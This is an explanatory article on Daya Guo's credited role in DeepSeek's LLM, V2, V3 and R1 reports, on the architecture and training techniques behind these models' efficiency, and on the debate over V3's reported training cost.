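# Daya Guo and the DeepSeek LLM, V2 and V3 base-model reports

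## What the author lists say about Daya Guo's part

Daya Guo (郭达雅) is a Chinese AI researcher who worked at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek from 2023 until early 2026. He is an author of the reports on three of its language models, DeepSeek LLM, DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-V3. Neither the author lists nor later accounts of his career link him to a particular part of any of these models. His specific credit is for work on DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that the company built on V3 and released in January 2025.

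A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. In the first stage of training, it learns to predict the next token across a very large amount of raw text. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage but hasn't been trained to follow instructions or reason at length. Post-training then uses worked examples or rewards to turn it into an assistant or a reasoning model.

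DeepSeek LLM (January 2024) is a dense model, which means it uses all of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to process every token. Its larger version has 67 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V2 (May 2024) and DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which pass each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V2 has 236 billion parameters and uses 21 billion per token, while V3 has 671 billion and uses 37 billion. DeepSeek also uses the name DeepSeek-V3 for the post-trained chat model, so the base model is called DeepSeek-V3-Base.

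### The order of the names

In computer-science papers, the first author usually did the largest share of the work, and the last often supervised it. All three base-model reports list their authors alphabetically, so Guo's position in the lists doesn't indicate his role. The table below follows dblp's *Daya Guo*, his page in a large computer-science bibliography, and leaves out the collective byline "DeepSeek-AI" that heads several of the lists.

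| Paper | Date | Order of names | Guo's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | January 2024 | Alphabetical by surname | 16th |
| DeepSeek-Coder | January 2024 | Not alphabetical | 1st of 13 |
| DeepSeekMath | February 2024 | Not alphabetical | Last of 9 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | Alphabetical by first name | 10th |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | June 2024 | Not alphabetical | 2nd of 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Alphabetical by first name | 12th |
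| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Core contributors first, roughly by first name | 1st |

Guo's shift from 16th to 10th to 12th is not evidence of a change in Guo's contribution. The lists are alphabetical, and after the first report DeepSeek switched from sorting by surname to sorting by first name, which moved Guo up because D comes before G. Xiao Bi moved much further, from first on DeepSeek LLM to somewhere past eightieth among V3's researchers and engineers, with no sign that Bi's part in the work had shrunk. DeepSeek's founder, Wenfeng Liang, is near the middle of the same V3 list.

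The V3 report has an appendix on contributions that divides the authors into "Research & Engineering", "Data Annotation" and "Business & Compliance". According to a note below the list, names are in alphabetical order by first name within each role. Guo is under "Research & Engineering" with about 150 other people. This is the only technical heading, so it covers both the people who wrote the low-level code for the chips and those who assembled the training text. The appendix therefore establishes only that Guo was on the technical side of V3.

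Authorship alone is weak evidence of what Guo contributed, because the author lists are so long. The Hoover Institution (2026) counted 356 authors across the seven DeepSeek papers it treats as foundational.

### The R1 contribution statement

The January 2026 version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is far more informative. It separates 18 core contributors from a much longer list of other contributors, and Guo's name comes first among the 18. That is why profiles such as Tech Buzz China's *GUO Daya (郭达雅)* (2026) describe him as "first author of DeepSeek-R1 paper". He is literally the first author, but the core list is alphabetical by first name too, and Daya comes before Dejian, Haowei and everyone else on it.

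The 2025 order, which dblp preserves, is not fully alphabetical by given name. Ruoyu Zhang comes before Qihao Zhu, for example, and Peiyi Wang is ninth, so the original list may not have been sorted purely alphabetically. The first four names, though, are the same in both versions and in alphabetical order. Guo's membership in the core group therefore tells us something about his part, but he is listed first in it mostly because of his name.

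This version includes a paragraph on who did what. The R1 team wrote that Guo and Peiyi Wang jointly showed that rewarding a model only for the outcome of its reasoning leads it to develop long chains of thought. They wrote that the two contributed equally to R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, and that this work "laid the foundation for R1". Guo also helped keep reinforcement learning stable on MoE models. With Zhibin Gou and Ruoyu Zhang, he oversaw the last phase of training and monitored the run.

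This is the company's own account, and Guo is a co-author of it. But it is much better evidence than a position in an author list, because 17 other core contributors put their names to the same division of credit, including people with an obvious interest in keeping credit for their own work.

The paragraph is also evidence only about post-training. The work on stability comes closest to the base models, since it deals with the MoE design that V2 and V3 share, but it concerns what happens to such a model during reinforcement learning. The paragraph doesn't cover whether Guo helped DeepSeek design or pretrain the model.

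The same paragraph of *DeepSeek-R1* credits Junxiao Song with proposing Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement-learning method behind R1. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to one question, and the method scores each answer against the others in its group. The paper also credits Song with writing the first implementation and introducing rule-based rewards for mathematics tasks. Peiyi Wang and Runxin Xu later refined the method. GRPO comes from the DeepSeekMath paper, which lists Guo last and Song fifth of nine authors, so the author order could lead readers to credit Guo instead.

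### Links from the smaller papers to V3

Guo's papers with smaller teams might suggest what he did on the base models, even if the big reports don't reveal it. Their author lists aren't alphabetical, so the order of names carries some meaning. He is the first author of DeepSeek-Coder, a paper on models for programming, and the second author of its successor, DeepSeek-Coder-V2. He is listed last on DeepSeekMath, which is harder to interpret because the last author is often the project's supervisor, but not always.

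The clearest link is between DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and V3, which were both trained with a technique called fill-in-the-middle. In ordinary training, the model continues a document from left to right. For fill-in-the-middle, the developers cut a document into a beginning, a middle and an end, then rearrange the pieces so that the model reads the beginning and the end before it produces the middle. A programmer does something similar when adding lines inside an existing function. While training DeepSeek-Coder-V2, DeepSeek's researchers observed that the technique didn't make the model worse at ordinary prediction. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* cites that observation when it introduces the technique for V3, where DeepSeek applied it at a rate of 0.1, or to roughly one document in ten.

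Fill-in-the-middle, an ingredient of DeepSeek-V3-Base, has a documented origin in a paper whose second author is Guo. But that paper has 38 other authors, and the V3 report does not connect fill-in-the-middle with any individual author.

DeepSeekMath introduced GRPO, which DeepSeek used in V3's post-training. The method helped shape the chat model and, later, R1. It played no part in making DeepSeek-V3-Base, which existed before post-training began.

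The connection with DeepSeek-Coder is looser still, and is mostly one of subject. V3's developers used a larger share of mathematical and programming text in the training data than V2 had, and Guo's smaller papers are about code and mathematics. V3's base model was much better than V2's at both, scoring 65.2% against 43.3% on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, and 61.6% against 43.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems. But DeepSeek's researchers attribute V3's gains over V2 to a better architecture, a larger model, more training tokens and better data. They don't separate out the effect of the extra code and mathematics, so nobody can tell from the scores how much it contributed, let alone how much of that was due to one person.

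These links show influence inside the company but do not prove who did the work on V3. A later project can use a technique without involving its inventors, and many other people could have brought these techniques to V3. Qihao Zhu, the first author of DeepSeek-Coder-V2, and Zhihong Shao, the first author of DeepSeekMath, are also listed under "Research & Engineering" on V3.

R1 also gives a good reason not to guess a person's role from past expertise. The R1 team credits Guo for R1-Zero and the training runs, and Qihao Zhu, Z.F. Wu and Dejian Yang for the work on code. Someone who knew only Guo's publication list would probably have guessed that he led the programming tasks. A similar guess about his role in V3 could also be wrong.

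### Career and public record

Guo studied at Sun Yat-sen University, which he entered in 2014 according to Futu, a Chinese brokerage's news platform. In his last undergraduate year he won a place on a joint doctoral programme with Microsoft Research Asia, under Jian Yin of the university and Ming Zhou. In 2020 he received a Microsoft fellowship given to 12 doctoral students a year in the Asia-Pacific region. His earliest papers are mostly about question answering and turning questions into database queries. From 2020, many of his papers are about models of programming languages. dblp lists him as second author of CodeBERT (2020) and first author of GraphCodeBERT (2021) and UniXcoder (2022). DeepSeek-Coder continues that line of work.

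Guo joined DeepSeek after finishing his doctorate in 2023, according to Futu and TMTPost's *DeepSeek产品部，交给了一个量化交易员*, a contributed column from October 2026 whose title means roughly "DeepSeek's product department, handed to a quantitative trader". Neither is a strong source, and they give different birth years for him (1995 in Futu, 1994 in TMTPost). But the publication record supports their joining date, since his name was on three DeepSeek papers by the end of February 2024. A joining date of July 2024 would conflict with those papers, unless it marks some later formality.

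In April 2026, news came that Guo had left DeepSeek. In *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek*, Wang (2026) relayed for Bloomberg a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost, which cited unnamed sources. According to the report, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had hired Guo to work on large AI models for total pay that could average 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year, depending on the value of his stock options. Li Liang, a vice-president of ByteDance's Douyin Group, disputed the reported pay the same day. According to a summary by Yicai Global (2026), he said that everyone who joins Seed, ByteDance's AI research team, gets the same structure of cash plus options that vest over four years. The summary contains no plain confirmation or denial of the hire itself.

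Later accounts mostly treat the move as fact. Tech Buzz China still wrote "reportedly" in June, but by October TMTPost stated the move without a hedge and said that The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, had confirmed it through several sources in April. The column dates his departure to March 2026. This fits the January 2026 version of the R1 report, which puts an asterisk next to the names of authors who have left DeepSeek but not next to Guo's. The move is therefore well attested, though largely by unnamed sources.

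TMTPost also says Guo's motive was to work on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools. DeepSeek gave agents low priority at the time, while ByteDance was willing to fund them and made him one of the leads of Seed's agent work. This may well be right, but it is second-hand, as neither the column nor Wang nor Yicai Global quotes him.

DeepSeek's reports are not evidence of Guo's personal views, especially on AI safety. *DeepSeek-R1* includes an ethics and safety statement in which DeepSeek rates the model's built-in safety as moderate, comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024. The company also warns that users could get around the safeguards to obtain dangerous material, such as plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning could make such plans more workable. The statement presents DeepSeek's position, and Guo is one of the paper's many co-authors.

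## How the models reduced computation and memory

DeepSeek-V3 has ten times as many parameters as the larger DeepSeek LLM, but it uses only about half as many for each token. It also needs much less memory to keep track of a long text. These savings come mainly from DeepSeekMoE, DeepSeek's version of mixture-of-experts, and multi-head latent attention (MLA). DeepSeek introduced both at scale in V2 and kept them in V3.

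All of these models are Transformers, the standard architecture for language models. A Transformer is a stack of layers, 61 of them in V3. Each layer has an attention step, in which the model draws on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, in which it processes each token separately. DeepSeekMoE saves computation by changing the feed-forward step, and MLA saves memory by changing the attention step.

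### Mixture-of-experts

In a dense model, every token passes through one large feed-forward network in each layer. V3 works this way only in its first three layers. Each of the other 58 has 257 much smaller networks, the experts, and runs nine of them per token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, this happens in four steps:

1. A router compares the token's vector (the 7,168 numbers that represent it at that point) with a learned vector for each of 256 "routed" experts. Each comparison produces a score between 0 and 1.
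2. The router selects the eight experts with the highest scores. The other 248 do no work for this token.
3. The router rescales the eight scores so that they add up to 1.
4. The layer adds the eight outputs together, weighted by those scores. It also adds the output of one shared expert, which runs for every token, and the token's original vector.

The shared expert is there to hold knowledge that almost any text needs, so that the routed experts don't each have to learn it. The small size of the experts is also deliberate. As Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, explain, conventional MoE models send each token to one or two larger experts, and DeepSeekMoE splits these into pieces. Suppose a layer has 64 experts and uses two per token, which allows 2,016 possible pairs. If the designers cut each expert into four and use eight of the resulting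 256, the computation stays the same but there are about 410 trillion possible combinations. (V3 can't use all of them, because it limits each token to experts on at most four machines.)

V3's parameter counts follow from these figures. Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters. The 256 routed experts in each of 58 layers have about 654 billion parameters in total, and the shared experts raise that to 656 billion. A token uses nine experts per layer, or about 23 billion parameters. The rest of the model has another 14 or 15 billion parameters, mostly in the attention steps, and every token uses them. Adding these to the experts' total and active counts gives the published figures of 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active.

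*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a hardware paper by DeepSeek researchers, compares V3's training computation with that of dense models. It gives about 250 billion arithmetic operations per token for V3, 2,448 billion for Meta's LLaMA-3.1 405B and 394 billion for Alibaba's Qwen 72B. V3 needs about a tenth of the computation per token of LLaMA-3.1 405B, but only about a third less than Qwen 72B. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3's base model beat both on most benchmarks. The three models had different training data, though, so those results don't isolate the effect of MoE.

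MoE still requires all 671 billion parameters to be available in memory, because any of the experts might have to process the next token. The parameters take up about 671 GB even at one byte each. MoE also adds communication between processors. During training, DeepSeek spread each layer's routed experts over 64 processors in eight machines, and tokens had to travel between them. Moving the data took about as long as the computation, so DeepSeek overlapped the two with a scheduling method called DualPipe.

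### Keeping the experts equally busy

Without load balancing, a router tends to send too many tokens to a few experts. The processors that hold those experts take longer to finish, and the others have to wait for them. The less-used experts also get little training, which makes the router even less likely to select them.

The usual remedy is to add a penalty for imbalance to the training loss. The penalty multiplies each expert's share of the tokens by its average score and sums the results. A strong penalty can make predictions less accurate because it pushes tokens towards less suitable experts. Wang and Kantarcioglu also point out that if all the experts have the same average score, the penalty is the same however unevenly the router distributes the tokens.

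V3 relies mainly on a different method, which gives each routed expert a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when it picks the top eight. After each training step, the system lowers the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raises that of underused ones by the same amount. The bias affects only the selection. For example, suppose two experts with scores of 0.62 and 0.61 are competing for the last place, and only the first has a bias, of −0.02, because it has been overloaded. Its adjusted score is 0.60, so the router picks the second expert and weights its output using the original score of 0.61.

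DeepSeek calls this method "auxiliary-loss-free", although V3 still uses a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. DeepSeek's researchers tested the method at two model sizes. At each size, they trained one model with the usual penalty and another with the bias instead, on the same data and with otherwise the same design. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent.

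| Test | 15.7B model, penalty | 15.7B model, bias | 228.7B model, penalty | 228.7B model, bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 37.3 | 39.3 | 66.7 | 67.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 51.0 | 51.8 | 68.3 | 67.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 22.0 | 22.6 | 40.2 | 46.3 |
| MBPP (programming) | 36.6 | 35.8 | 59.2 | 61.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27.1 | 29.6 | 70.7 | 74.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 10.9 | 11.1 | 37.2 | 39.6 |

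In the full results, the bias method did better on nine of the ten measures for the smaller model and eight of ten for the larger one. Most of the gains are small, and the biggest, on HumanEval, is ten more correct answers out of 164. The report doesn't show how much scores would vary between repeated training runs, but the overall pattern is still reasonable evidence that the method helps a little.

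A further experiment in the same report suggests that the bias method helps because it lets experts specialise, rather than because it avoids a penalty. The penalty in the comparison worked on each text separately, so it discouraged the model from sending most of a Python file, for example, to experts that specialise in code. The bias method balances the load only across a whole batch of texts. When DeepSeek's researchers tried a penalty that also worked across the batch, it did as well as the bias. In models with about a billion parameters, prediction error on unseen text was 2.258 with the per-text penalty and 2.253 with either of the other methods. In models with three billion, it was 2.085 against 2.080.

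The 2024 paper that introduced DeepSeekMoE has 17 authors. Damai Dai is the first, and Daya Guo is not among them, according to the reference list of *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026). For the bias method, the V3 report cites a separate 2024 paper, and Guo is not its first author either.

### Multi-head latent attention

To write a new token, the model computes a query from the latest token and compares it with a key for each token so far. The better the match, the more the model takes from that token's value, a vector containing the information to pass on. In each layer of V3, 128 attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own keys and values.

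The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the model stores them in a key-value (KV) cache instead of recomputing them. The cache grows with every token, and the model must read all of it to generate the next one. Zhao and colleagues explain that memory speed then becomes the bottleneck, rather than arithmetic speed.

Each of V3's heads uses keys and values of 128 numbers. With standard attention, the model would have to store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. MLA compresses them. If h is the token's vector of 7,168 numbers, the model computes

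c = W·h

where W is a learned matrix and c has only 512 numbers. Two more learned matrices, A and B, can reconstruct the keys k and values v for all 128 heads:

k = A·c and v = B·c

The model stores c instead of k and v, and it doesn't have to reconstruct k and v for every earlier token, which would be slow. The match between a query q and a key is q·(A·c), which equals (Aᵀ·q)·c. The model can therefore transform the new query once and compare it directly with the compressed vectors. A similar rearrangement avoids applying B to each compressed vector separately.

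V3 represents word order by rotating queries and keys through angles that depend on each token's position in the text, which breaks this shortcut. Ji, Guo (Bin Guo of East China Normal University, not Daya Guo) and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Economical Inference* that the rotation sits between the query and the matrix A and changes with the distance between the two tokens, so no fixed matrix can combine them. DeepSeek therefore left the compressed part unrotated and added a separate key of 64 numbers that carries the position. All the heads in a layer share this key. The model adds the match on position to the match on content.

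V3 therefore stores 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token per layer, about 57 times fewer than 32,768. The next table shows the memory needed for an answer of 32,768 tokens, at two bytes per number. The per-token figures for V3, Qwen and LLaMA are from Zhao and colleagues.

| Model | Numbers per token per layer | Layers | Cache per token | Cache for 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 with MLA | 576 | 61 | 70 KB | 2.3 GB |
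| DeepSeek-V3 with standard attention (hypothetical) | 32,768 | 61 | 3,998 KB | 131 GB |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 2,048 | 80 | 328 KB | 10.7 GB |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 2,048 | 126 | 516 KB | 16.9 GB |

The 131 GB figure is for a model that DeepSeek never built, and MLA's saving is smaller when measured against real competitors. Qwen and LLaMA already used grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. V3's cache is about 4.7 times smaller than Qwen's and 7.3 times smaller than LLaMA's, partly because V3 has fewer layers. Per layer, MLA stores about 3.6 times less than either model does.

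Wang and Kantarcioglu note that MLA outperformed standard attention in DeepSeek's own tests for V2. They find this surprising, since MLA's compressed vector can't hold as much information as full keys and values. They suspect that the separate position key is responsible, but DeepSeek published no experiment that tests it alone.

Ji and colleagues provide some outside evidence from converting existing models to MLA with a small amount of extra training. Cutting the cache of Meta's Llama2-7B by 87.5% lowered its average score on six tests of knowledge and common sense by 1.3 points. The same cut lowered the average for a much smaller model, with 135 million parameters, by 3.3 points. These results suggest that switching to MLA reduces the performance of a model designed without it. They don't contradict DeepSeek's result, because a model that uses MLA from the start can learn to work within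 the compression.

### V2's savings over DeepSeek 67B

When DeepSeek announced V2, it said the model had 42.5% lower training costs, a 93.3% smaller KV cache and 5.76 times the maximum generation throughput compared with its dense 67-billion-parameter model, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek-V2 is a Chinese flagship open source Mixture-of-Experts model*. Generation throughput is the number of tokens the system can produce per second for all its users together. *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, also puts the training saving at over 40%.

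These figures compare V2 with DeepSeek's own earlier 67B model, not with competitors' models. V2 uses 21 billion parameters per token, 69% fewer than the 67B model, but its training cost was only 42.5% lower. Communication between experts probably explains some of the difference.

The 93.3% reduction in V2's cache probably comes from lower-precision storage as well as MLA. A later report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), gives that model's cache as 890 bytes per token, 437 times smaller than that of "DeepSeek-V1". If V1 means the 67B model, the older cache took about 389 KB per token. V2 stores as many numbers per layer as V3 and has a similar number of layers, so at two bytes per number it would need about 70 KB, a saving of 82%. To reach 93.3%, it would have to store each number in about six bits instead of sixteen.

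### Multi-token prediction

V3 added multi-token prediction, a training method in which a small extra module learns to predict the token after the next one. This gives the model more to learn from at each position. Developers can remove the module after training or use it to draft tokens that the main model checks. The online primer *DeepSeek V3* reports that the main model accepts 85–90% of these drafts, which makes generating text about 1.8 times as fast.

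In DeepSeek's test on a model with 228.7 billion parameters, the method raised the HumanEval score from 44.5% to 53.7% but lowered the MMLU score slightly, from 67.5% to 66.6%. Wang and Kantarcioglu point out that the module also adds training time, which the test didn't account for.

### What later models kept

DeepSeek's 2026 models still use the MoE design but have replaced MLA. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, one with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and one with 284 billion, 13 billion of them active. Both use small routed experts, one shared expert per layer and the bias method of balancing. They run six routed experts per token instead of eight, and no longer limit how many machines a token can be sent to. Multi-token prediction is unchanged.

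While training these models, DeepSeek's researchers encountered sudden jumps in prediction error. They traced the jumps to extreme values in the MoE layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. They found two fixes that worked in practice, but wrote that they didn't fully understand why.

MLA makes each token's cache entry smaller but still stores one entry per token. V4's attention also reduces the number of entries. Some layers merge every four tokens into one entry and then read only the most relevant entries, while others merge every 128 tokens. With a million tokens of text, the larger V4 model needs 10% of the cache that its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, would use. As in MLA, all the heads in V4 share a single compressed vector.

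*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, from September 2026, shrinks the cache further by sharing entries between layers and storing them in about four bits per number. The cache takes 890 bytes per token, about a seventy-ninth of V3's 70 KB, not counting a small additional store for the most recent tokens. The model keeps DeepSeekMoE and the bias method, now with separate biases for text and images. It drops multi-token prediction from the main training run and instead uses a drafting module that DeepSeek trains afterwards.

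Researchers outside DeepSeek took up MLA within about a year of V2. Ji and colleagues, from Fudan University, East China Normal University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the surveillance-equipment company Hikvision, combined it with lower-precision storage to shrink Llama2-7B's cache by 92%, with a 0.5% drop on LongBench, a test of long texts. This was a research project on existing models, so it is evidence of interest in the design but not of commercial adoption.

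## What the V3 training-cost figure includes

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, and V3 became known in early 2025 as the "$6 million" model. The figure is the price of renting the processors for the final training run. It leaves out most of what DeepSeek spent developing the model, and it is not the cost of R1.

DeepSeek's researchers counted the cost in GPU hours, each of which is one graphics processor running for one hour. The processor was the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives these figures, at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour:

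| Stage | H800 GPU hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Context extension is further training on longer texts, which raised the length V3 can handle from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000. The rent of $2 per GPU-hour is an assumption, since DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster. At $3, the same run would cost $8.4 million.

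"DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" states that the total excludes earlier research and "ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment compares models with and without a particular component, as in the load-balancing tests. Salaries and hardware purchases are also separate costs, although a rental price already covers some of the cost of the hardware.

In *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Gregory Allen made the same point about the earlier experiments. He also said, incorrectly, that the figure leaves out post-training, for which the table lists 5,000 hours. But the table has no entry for training the R1-series model that DeepSeek used to teach the V3 chat model to reason.

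### Checking the figure

The GPU hours are consistent with the report's other figures. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report gives 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens and 14.8 trillion tokens, which makes 2.664 million GPU hours, or about 54 days on 2,048 GPUs.

A further check is whether the processors could have done the work in that time. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. For V3, this gives

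6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

or about 340 trillion per second for each GPU. The utilisation figures that Zhao and colleagues published imply a maximum of about 989 trillion per second for the H800 with 16-bit numbers, and 8-bit arithmetic can in theory double that. V3's training therefore ran at about 35% of the 16-bit maximum, or 17% of the 8-bit one. The relevant limit is somewhere in between, because V3 used both.

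The research group Epoch AI did a similar calculation in *What went into training DeepSeek R1* and got a utilisation of 23% of the 8-bit maximum. Its figure differs because it assumed a slower version of the H800 than the one Zhao and colleagues describe. Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had under-reported the cost. It wrote that, with such ordinary utilisation, the real puzzle was why the run had been so expensive.

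Some sceptics doubted the figure because they thought V3 performed too well for so little computation. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much to train and did worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI answers that Llama lacked many of V3's improvements in architecture, and perhaps in data.

The check shows that the stated run fits into the stated hours, but not that DeepSeek stated the run correctly. Dario Amodei points out in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that outsiders can verify the size of the model but not the number of training tokens. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens and twice as many hours, the speed per GPU would be the same and the check would still succeed. Zhao and colleagues measured 272.8 billion tokens a day on the cluster, which again gives 54 days, but they also work for DeepSeek.

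### 8-bit arithmetic

V3 took few GPU hours to train partly because it uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. Using 8-bit arithmetic (FP8) and a scheduling method called DualPipe also helped.

Developers usually train language models mostly with 16-bit numbers. FP8 numbers take up half the memory, and the H800 can in theory multiply them twice as fast. But they cover a narrow range. In the format DeepSeek chose, the largest value is 448 and the smallest positive value is about 0.002.

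The standard remedy is to multiply a whole table of numbers by one scaling factor, so that its largest entry just fits. This works badly when there are outliers. Suppose most entries are around 0.001 and one is 1,000. Scaling the outlier down to 448 turns 0.001 into 0.00045, which rounds to zero. DeepSeek's engineers instead gave a separate factor to each group of 128 consecutive numbers in a token's vector and to each 128-by-128 block of parameters. An outlier then affects only its own group or block.

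The H800 also loses accuracy when it adds up FP8 products, because it keeps only about 14 bits of the running total. In a preliminary test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's software therefore moves the partial sum into a 32-bit register after every 128 products. It also keeps the more sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, at higher precision.

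To test the method, DeepSeek's researchers trained each of two MoE models twice, once with FP8 and once with 16-bit numbers. One model had about 16 billion parameters and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the other had about 230 billion and trained on about 0.9 trillion. For both, the relative difference in prediction error stayed below 0.25%, which the researchers consider within the normal randomness of training.

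This is good evidence that FP8 does little harm, but 0.25% may not be negligible, since the better load-balancing methods in V3's tests reduced prediction error by about the same proportion. DeepSeek also never trained V3 itself with 16-bit numbers for comparison. The details of the scaling matter too. Training of a 16-billion-parameter model failed when the researchers used 128-by-128 blocks for the gradients, the values used to adjust the model's weights.

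The test's cost also gives an idea of how much the headline figure excludes. If the larger model used 21 billion parameters per token, as the similar DeepSeek-V2 does, training it twice took about 7% as many operations as pre-training V3. At V3's efficiency, this one experiment would have cost about $370,000.

### Overlapping communication with computation

DeepSeek split V3's layers into 16 stages on different processors, like an assembly line. Each batch of text passes forward through the stages to produce predictions, then backward to produce corrections. Processors sit idle while waiting for work from another stage. The processors also have to send tokens to experts on other machines.

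Epoch AI estimated that if all the traffic went over the network between machines, sending tokens to their experts on the forward pass alone would take about 11 days. With the return trips and the backward pass, communication could take longer than the whole 55-day run.

DualPipe pairs a forward pass for one batch with a backward pass for another and breaks both into short steps. While the processor computes attention or runs experts for one batch, the other batch's data is in transit. DualPipe also feeds batches into the pipeline from both ends, which reduces idle time. The system must keep two copies of the parameters, but this adds little memory per processor because the experts are spread across many processors.

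To overlap communication with computation, DeepSeek reserved 20 of the 132 computing units on each H800 for communication, which left fewer for computation. Zhao and colleagues measured each training step at 19.9 seconds, of which processors still spent about 2.1 seconds waiting for other stages.

### The additional cost of R1

The $5.576 million doesn't include the reinforcement learning that turned V3's base model into R1. The January 2026 version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives that cost separately, again at $2 per GPU hour:

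| Part of the work | H800 GPU hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The $5.576 million figure covers training V3, the base for R1, but not the further training that made R1 a reasoning model, which cost $294,000. The two figures add up to $5.87 million, of which R1's own training is only 5%. This sum covers only the successful runs, not the R1 team's earlier experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 processors, for which the team gives no cost.

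Before DeepSeek published these figures, Epoch AI estimated R1's additional cost at about $1 million, more than three times the actual amount. It had assumed that the model generated 65,536 answers per training step, as in an earlier DeepSeek paper, but the actual number was 512, or 128 times fewer. The cost was not nearly that much lower than the estimate, so R1's training probably used the processors much less efficiently than Epoch AI had assumed.

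### DeepSeek's total spending

The best-known criticism of the "$6 million" figure came from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) compared it to quoting one item in a product's bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. They estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They put the servers at about $1.6 billion and their operating costs at $944 million. They were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. They also wrote that developing MLA alone had taken a team several months.

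Their basic point is right, and DeepSeek's own list of exclusions supports it. But their totals aren't the "true" cost of V3, because DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and the two companies used them for trading and serving customers as well as research. The same hardware can also train many models, since V3's 2.788 million GPU hours would occupy 10,000 H800s for less than 12 days.

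The estimates are also hard to check because the article gives few details of how the firm reached them. Amodei, the chief executive of the competing company Anthropic, estimated that 50,000 Hopper chips cost about $1 billion and concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of US labs. He took the number of chips from press reports and said he couldn't be certain of it, so his estimate doesn't independently confirm the firm's.

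Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that the R1 paper didn't mention computing power because the amount would reveal that DeepSeek had more GPUs than people thought. That inference now looks doubtful, because DeepSeek later reported that the amount was small and needed only 512 GPUs at a time. Although this is DeepSeek's own account, the original omission was weak evidence of undisclosed GPUs.

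### Whether the cost followed a trend

Amodei accepted the $6 million for the sake of argument but objected to the comparison with American companies. He wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions, and that Anthropic had trained it 9–12 months before he wrote.

He then estimated a normal cost reduction. If the cost of a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year, an equally good model should by then have been three or four times cheaper. He judged V3 to be worse than the leading US models and counted that as another factor of two, so a cost about eight times lower would have been normal. Eight times V3's cost is about $45 million, and a few tens of millions is probably less than that, so he concluded that V3 was "on-trend at best".

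The conclusion depends heavily on the fourfold rate, which Amodei presents as a guess. In 2020 he and his colleagues estimated a rate of 1.68-fold a year from better algorithms alone. At that rate, V3 should have been only about 3.4 times cheaper, even with the allowance for lower quality, so its actual cost could well have been below the trend.

RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, gives some support for the higher rate. They report that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result about every eight months, while hardware performance per dollar doubles every two years. Combined, those figures also give a fourfold reduction in cost each year.

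If Amodei is right about the trend, it is a good argument against treating V3 as a sudden break in the economics of AI, but it doesn't make DeepSeek's work unimportant. Costs fall because researchers find improvements, and Amodei calls V3 "the real innovation" and R1 much less interesting as engineering. Patel and colleagues also expected prices to keep falling, but they credited DeepSeek with being first to combine this cost with this level of capability.

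### What the cost implies for export controls

The US began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with those rules. The H800 computes about as fast as the H100 for AI, but the links between GPUs in the same machine run at 400 GB per second instead of 900. The US banned exports of the H800 to China as well in October 2023.

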